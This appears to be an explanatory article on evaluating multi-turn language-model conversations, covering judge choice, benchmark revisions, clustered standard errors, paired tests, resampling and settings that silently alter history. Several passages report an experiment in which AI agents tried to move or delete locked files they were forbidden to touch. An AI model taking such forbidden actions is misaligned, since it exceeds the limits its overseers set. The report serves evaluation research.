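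Evaluators should also report how much work the model did alongside its error rate. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had an AI agent archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones, while a background program kept switching the locks. On 400 saved decisions, Qwen3.5-9B tried to move or delete a locked file five times when it acted without thinking but could see its old reasoning, and four times when it thought afresh without the old reasoning. However, it made only 24 safe moves of log files in the first setting, compared with 67 in the second. Because an agent can keep its violations low by doing little, Mouseli and Moayedi also report how often the agent finished the whole task without a violation.

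### Fixed rules and judges

A program can score some replies by a fixed rule. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) used only tasks that can be scored this way, with about 100 single-turn and 100 multi-turn versions of each. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the nine models tested, first in a single turn and then in a conversation.

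| Task | What counts as a pass | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a length limit set at the start | At most five sentences | 96 → 63 | 93 → 24 | 96 → 89 | 92 → 54 |
| Choose a tool | The right one of six | 100 → 99 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 47 |
| Record a restaurant booking | Date, time and party size all match | 100 → 86 | 96 → 84 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 89 |

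The great advantage of these rules is that anyone who applies them to the same replies should get the same scores. But a rule checks only what it specifies, so a one-word answer about the Byzantine Empire would pass the length test.

Rule-based scoring is also only as accurate as its answer key. In one of Myung's published examples, a user books a table for 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of people. The model answers 7 pm, but the key has 6 pm. Either the two columns are swapped or the model was marked wrong for a correct answer. GPT-5 generated the dialogues, the keys were produced along with them, and people checked only a sample.

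Most *MultiChallenge* items can't be scored by rule, because there are countless acceptable nut-free desserts. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues therefore gave the judge model one yes-or-no question per item. That makes the judge's task much easier, but the choice of judge still matters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives results for eight models with the benchmark's original judge, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a reasoning model. Six of them were:

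| Model | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8 | 50.1 | +6.3 |
| o3-mini | 39.9 | 50.2 | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | +16.1 |

Changing the judge changes the ranking, which a fixed difference in leniency would not do. GPT-4.1 nano goes from five points behind GPT-4o-mini to more than five ahead, and GPT-4.1's advertised lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI's staff found that GPT-4o often scored replies wrongly and that o3-mini was more accurate on the samples they inspected, but the post doesn't give the number of samples. In one row of the results, o3-mini was also judging its own replies.

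### A new judge and 54 changed items

According to Gupta and colleagues, Scale AI replaced the benchmark's judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in February 2026. It also revised about 54 of the 273 tasks, clarifying scoring questions or removing edge cases in which several answers could pass. It then reran the latest models and published a new ranking.

The revision probably improved the benchmark. Agreement between the judge and human raters rose by more than five percentage points, though the announcement doesn't give the starting figure. That figure is unlikely to have been the original paper's rate, which was above 90%, because five more points would leave almost no disagreement. The old judge probably agreed with human raters less often on newer models' replies.

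The old and new scores on Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' benchmark measure different things. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 with the original judge, 46.2 with o3-mini as the judge, and 39.43 on the current leaderboard. The revision may have made a difference even though the first and last scores are close, because a more generous judge could have offset stricter questions. The two effects might not cancel out for another model.

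With both judges and both sets of questions, the change splits into two parts:

new score − old score = [S(new judge, old questions) − S(old judge, old questions)] + [S(new judge, new questions) − S(new judge, old questions)]

If only the scoring question changed, the maintainers can make this comparison by rescoring the stored replies, even for models that no longer exist. Without the comparison, they should give the revised benchmark its own version number and start a new table. A graph that joined the old scores to the new ones would make the whole rise look like an improvement in the models.

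### Turns from the same conversation

Scoring every turn produces many results quickly, but turns from the same conversation add less information than turns from new conversations would. If a model misunderstands the user in turn 2, it will probably do badly in turns 3 and 4 as well.

Let m be the number of scored turns per conversation and r the correlation between the scores of two turns from the same conversation. With equally long conversations, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent turns by a factor called the design effect:

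design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Each turn contributes its own variance, which gives the 1, and shares some of it with the m − 1 other turns in its conversation, which gives the rest. With 200 conversations, six scored turns in each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 1,200 turns then carry as much information as 1,200 / 2.5 = 480 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is

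√(0.7 × 0.3 / 480) = 2.1 points

A calculation that treated all 1,200 turns as independent would give 1.3. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about ±4.1 points instead of ±2.6.

Longer conversations don't add much precision. Scoring twelve turns instead of six in each of the 200 conversations would raise the effective sample size from 480 to 558, while running 400 conversations of six turns would double it to 960.

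The 0.3 is an assumption, but results from other kinds of grouped questions suggest it is reasonable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the two kinds of standard error on real results from Anthropic models. The last column below gives the correlation implied by the ratio, assuming all groups are the same size.

| Test | What the questions in a group share | Questions per group | Ratio of correct to naive standard error | Implied correlation |
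|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | The same problem in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Conversations where each reply builds on the last could well have higher correlations than these. The mistake is apparently common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%, compared with 37% for the naive error in the example above.

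Repeated runs of one item also form a group, as do several items made from one conversation, such as the six versions of the lamp question. Myung tested whether accuracy fell from single-turn to multi-turn on 900 pairs of results per task, but these pairs come from nine models answering the same 100 or so dialogues. If the models' changes in accuracy on a dialogue correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 3.4, and the 900 pairs give only about as much information as 265 independent pairs.

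Dividing the test statistic by the design effect roughly corrects the test. For the booking task, this changes the statistic from 31.65 to 9.3, still well above the usual threshold of 3.84. It would be below the threshold, at 3.5, only if the nine models always changed together. So the drop is probably real, but the published p-value of 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ is far too small.

That test has a more basic problem. Its table gives an average multi-turn accuracy of 92.4% on bookings, but the nine models' scores in the main results average 86.1%. Error bars don't account for this kind of discrepancy, and readers could resolve it only if they had the score of every reply.

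### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, the natural thing to analyze is the difference on each item. Some conversations are hard for everyone, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of that shared difficulty. If SE(A) and SE(B) are the standard errors of the two averages and c is the correlation between the models' scores across conversations, then

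SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2c · SE(A) · SE(B))

Suppose two models are scored on the same conversations, each with a standard error of 2.1 points, and the correlation c between their scores is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 if each model had a separate set of conversations. A five-point lead would be clear with shared conversations but inconclusive with separate ones. In live conversations, the models share only the scenario, because the user's messages depend on their replies, so c will probably be lower and pairing will reduce the standard error less.

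The *MultiChallenge* leaderboard checks whether two confidence intervals overlap, which is much less sensitive than a paired test. With standard errors of 2.1, the intervals separate only at a difference of 8.2 points. An ordinary test of two independent scores requires a difference of 5.8 points, and the paired test requires 4.1.

The leaderboard's intervals are also too narrow to show how a model would do on other conversations of the same kind. One model scores 60.61 ± 0.38, but with 273 conversations and four equally weighted categories, the choice of conversations alone would give an interval of about ±6. The reported interval presumably reflects only how much the score might change if someone ran the test again on the same conversations.

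In practice, resampling is often easier than a formula, particularly for scores that average several categories. It works as follows:

1. Draw 200 conversations at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each one drawn, keep all its turns and both models' scores.
3. Calculate the difference between the models.
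4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

Resampling individual turns instead of whole conversations would repeat the error of the naive formula. Khraishi and colleagues resampled whole conversations to study model switches, keeping each conversation's scores with and without a switch together. Mouseli and Moayedi did the same for their agents. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for such comparisons.

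Miller also shows how to calculate in advance how small a difference a test can detect. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires about 970 independent questions. With *MultiChallenge*'s 273 conversations, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 11 points with one run per model and 6 points with ten. These differences would be somewhat smaller for models near the top of the scale, where scores vary less.

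Running each conversation more times reduces only the variation in the model's answers, so beyond a certain point only adding conversations helps. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the behavior under test. In Miller's true-or-false example, it also triples the smallest variance that repeated runs can reach. In the sharding experiments, even a temperature of zero didn't remove most of the variation.

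### Settings that change the history

All of this assumes that the model received the history the benchmark specifies. The stored conversation passes through several layers of software before it reaches the model, and each can change the text without producing an error.

The last layer is the chat template, which joins the list of messages into one text and marks who wrote each message. It can also omit content. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 templates delete the model's earlier reasoning by default and keep only its visible replies.

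System messages can disappear too. In OpenAI's interface, a developer can supply general instructions as a message within the conversation or in a separate field. When the next request continues from the stored response, the message stays in the history, but instructions in the separate field apply only to the request that contains them. Suppose a tester puts "never use commas" in that field for the first request only, then sends five follow-ups. The model doesn't receive the rule with any of the follow-ups, so if it uses commas, the results look as if it failed to keep following an earlier instruction.

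The same illusion arises when a history outgrows the model's limit and the software cuts the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. OpenAI, for example, offers automatic compaction above a threshold that the developer sets. Evaluators testing memory should switch such features off and treat an oversized history as an error. If they are testing the features themselves, they should store the shortened text, because a second run may produce a different summary.

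A repeated test should also reuse stored tool results. If the assistant looked up a flight in turn 2, a repetition a month later should give it that result instead of searching again. The laboratory has to keep the text in its own files, since OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days by default unless they belong to a saved conversation.

Limits on output can matter as much as limits on input. According to OpenAI's current guide, a reasoning model can use up its token limit before it writes any visible reply, so the guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. A similar problem might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.02 on the *MultiChallenge* leaderboard without thinking but only 37.15 with maximum thinking. The leaderboard gives no reason, and without the raw replies outsiders can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or ran out of tokens.

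### Earlier reasoning, kept or dropped

Whether a model receives its reasoning from earlier turns now depends on the provider, the interface and the model's age. OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 don't receive it by default, while the GPT-5.6 family does. A tester who compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 at default settings therefore changes both the model and the conversation history it receives. The reasoning.context setting controls this, and each response includes the mode used.

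Reasoning also can't pass from one OpenAI model family to another, so a history taken from a different family contains no reasoning. DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only when the conversation involves tool calls, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

The effect on scores can be large. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, found that some developers were dropping the reasoning of its model MiniMax-M2 by mistake, and published these scores:

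| Test | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |

These figures probably overstate what other models would lose, because MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view. They also don't all concern conversations. BrowseComp asks a single question that takes many searches, so the loss there comes from deleting reasoning between tool calls. A benchmark should therefore record separately whether reasoning is kept between tool calls and between user turns. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's later technical report, lists software engineering among the tasks with especially large gains, which seems inconsistent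 with the 2.2 points in the table.

Other developers and researchers found smaller effects. In *Why we built the Responses API*, Coffey and Mital (2025) report that GPT-5 does 5% better on τ-bench when OpenAI's newer interface preserves its reasoning. They give no details of the test, and the post promotes that interface. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning improves Qwen3 models' performance on multi-turn tool use by 2% to 5%.

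In ordinary conversation, keeping a model's earlier reasoning may not help. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four conversational tasks. When its earlier reasoning was kept, the model had lower average scores for reaching social goals and giving emotional support, and it obtained smaller donations when persuading people to donate. Its score improved only on the fourth task, from 0.51 to 0.57.

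Mouseli and Moayedi's locked-file experiment suggests why the effect varies. When Qwen3-8B could think before each command, keeping its old reasoning made no clear difference in episodes of eight turns, but it lowered the share of forbidden attempts by 2.8 points in episodes of sixteen. Old notes save work as long as they remain true, but in 75 cases the background program locked a file after the model had noted that it was unlocked. When the model acted in these cases without thinking again, it moved the file 31 times if it could see its earlier notes and 10 times if it couldn't. A conversation in which the user keeps changing the requirements may well resemble these cases more than it resembles a long web search.

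Some published scores come with a note that context management was used. MiniMax reports that M2.5 scored 76.3% on BrowseComp "with context management", compared with 44.0% for the earlier M2. Some of that rise may therefore come from the context management rather than the new model. Repeating the test would require knowing what the software removed and when.

### A record for one item

The following record is invented. It describes the lamp question in the version where an earlier assistant reply contains a wrong price.

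| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Lamp-04, version 2. Version 1 did not say whether a reply had to point out the error. |
| Group | Lamp. All six versions of the question share this label and are resampled together. |
| History | Fixed and borrowed. The user says that a desk lamp is listed at 120 with 40 off and asks for the price before tax. The assistant answers 90. |
| Authors | The item's writer wrote both messages and planted the error. |
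| Request | "And what is it with 25% tax?" |
| Single-turn counterpart | "A desk lamp costs 80 before tax. What does it cost with 25% tax?" |
| System message | None, in any field. |
| Exact input | The complete text after the chat template, stored as a file, with the template's version. For a hosted model, the complete request as sent. |
| Model | Provider, interface, exact dated version and date of the run. |
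| Reasoning | Medium effort. The history contains no earlier reasoning. The mode reported in the response is stored. |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, ten runs, at most 25,000 tokens of reasoning and reply. |
| Shortening | Truncation and summarizing off. An oversized input stops the run. |
| Tools | None. Otherwise, every call and its stored result. |
| Scored unit | The last reply, pass or fail. |
| Scoring rule | Pass if the final total is 100. Pointing out the earlier error is allowed but not required. A total of 112.50 fails. |
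| Scorer | A program, with its version. For a judge model, also its dated version, its prompt and the messages it sees. |
| Results | All ten replies in full, each with its score, its length and the reason it ended. |

With this record, another laboratory can rerun the item or rescore the old replies under a different rule. For example, if it thinks a good assistant must mention the wrong price, it can apply that standard to the ten stored replies without calling the model again. For a live conversation, the record would also need the simulator's settings and the complete transcript of every run, because the history differs each time.
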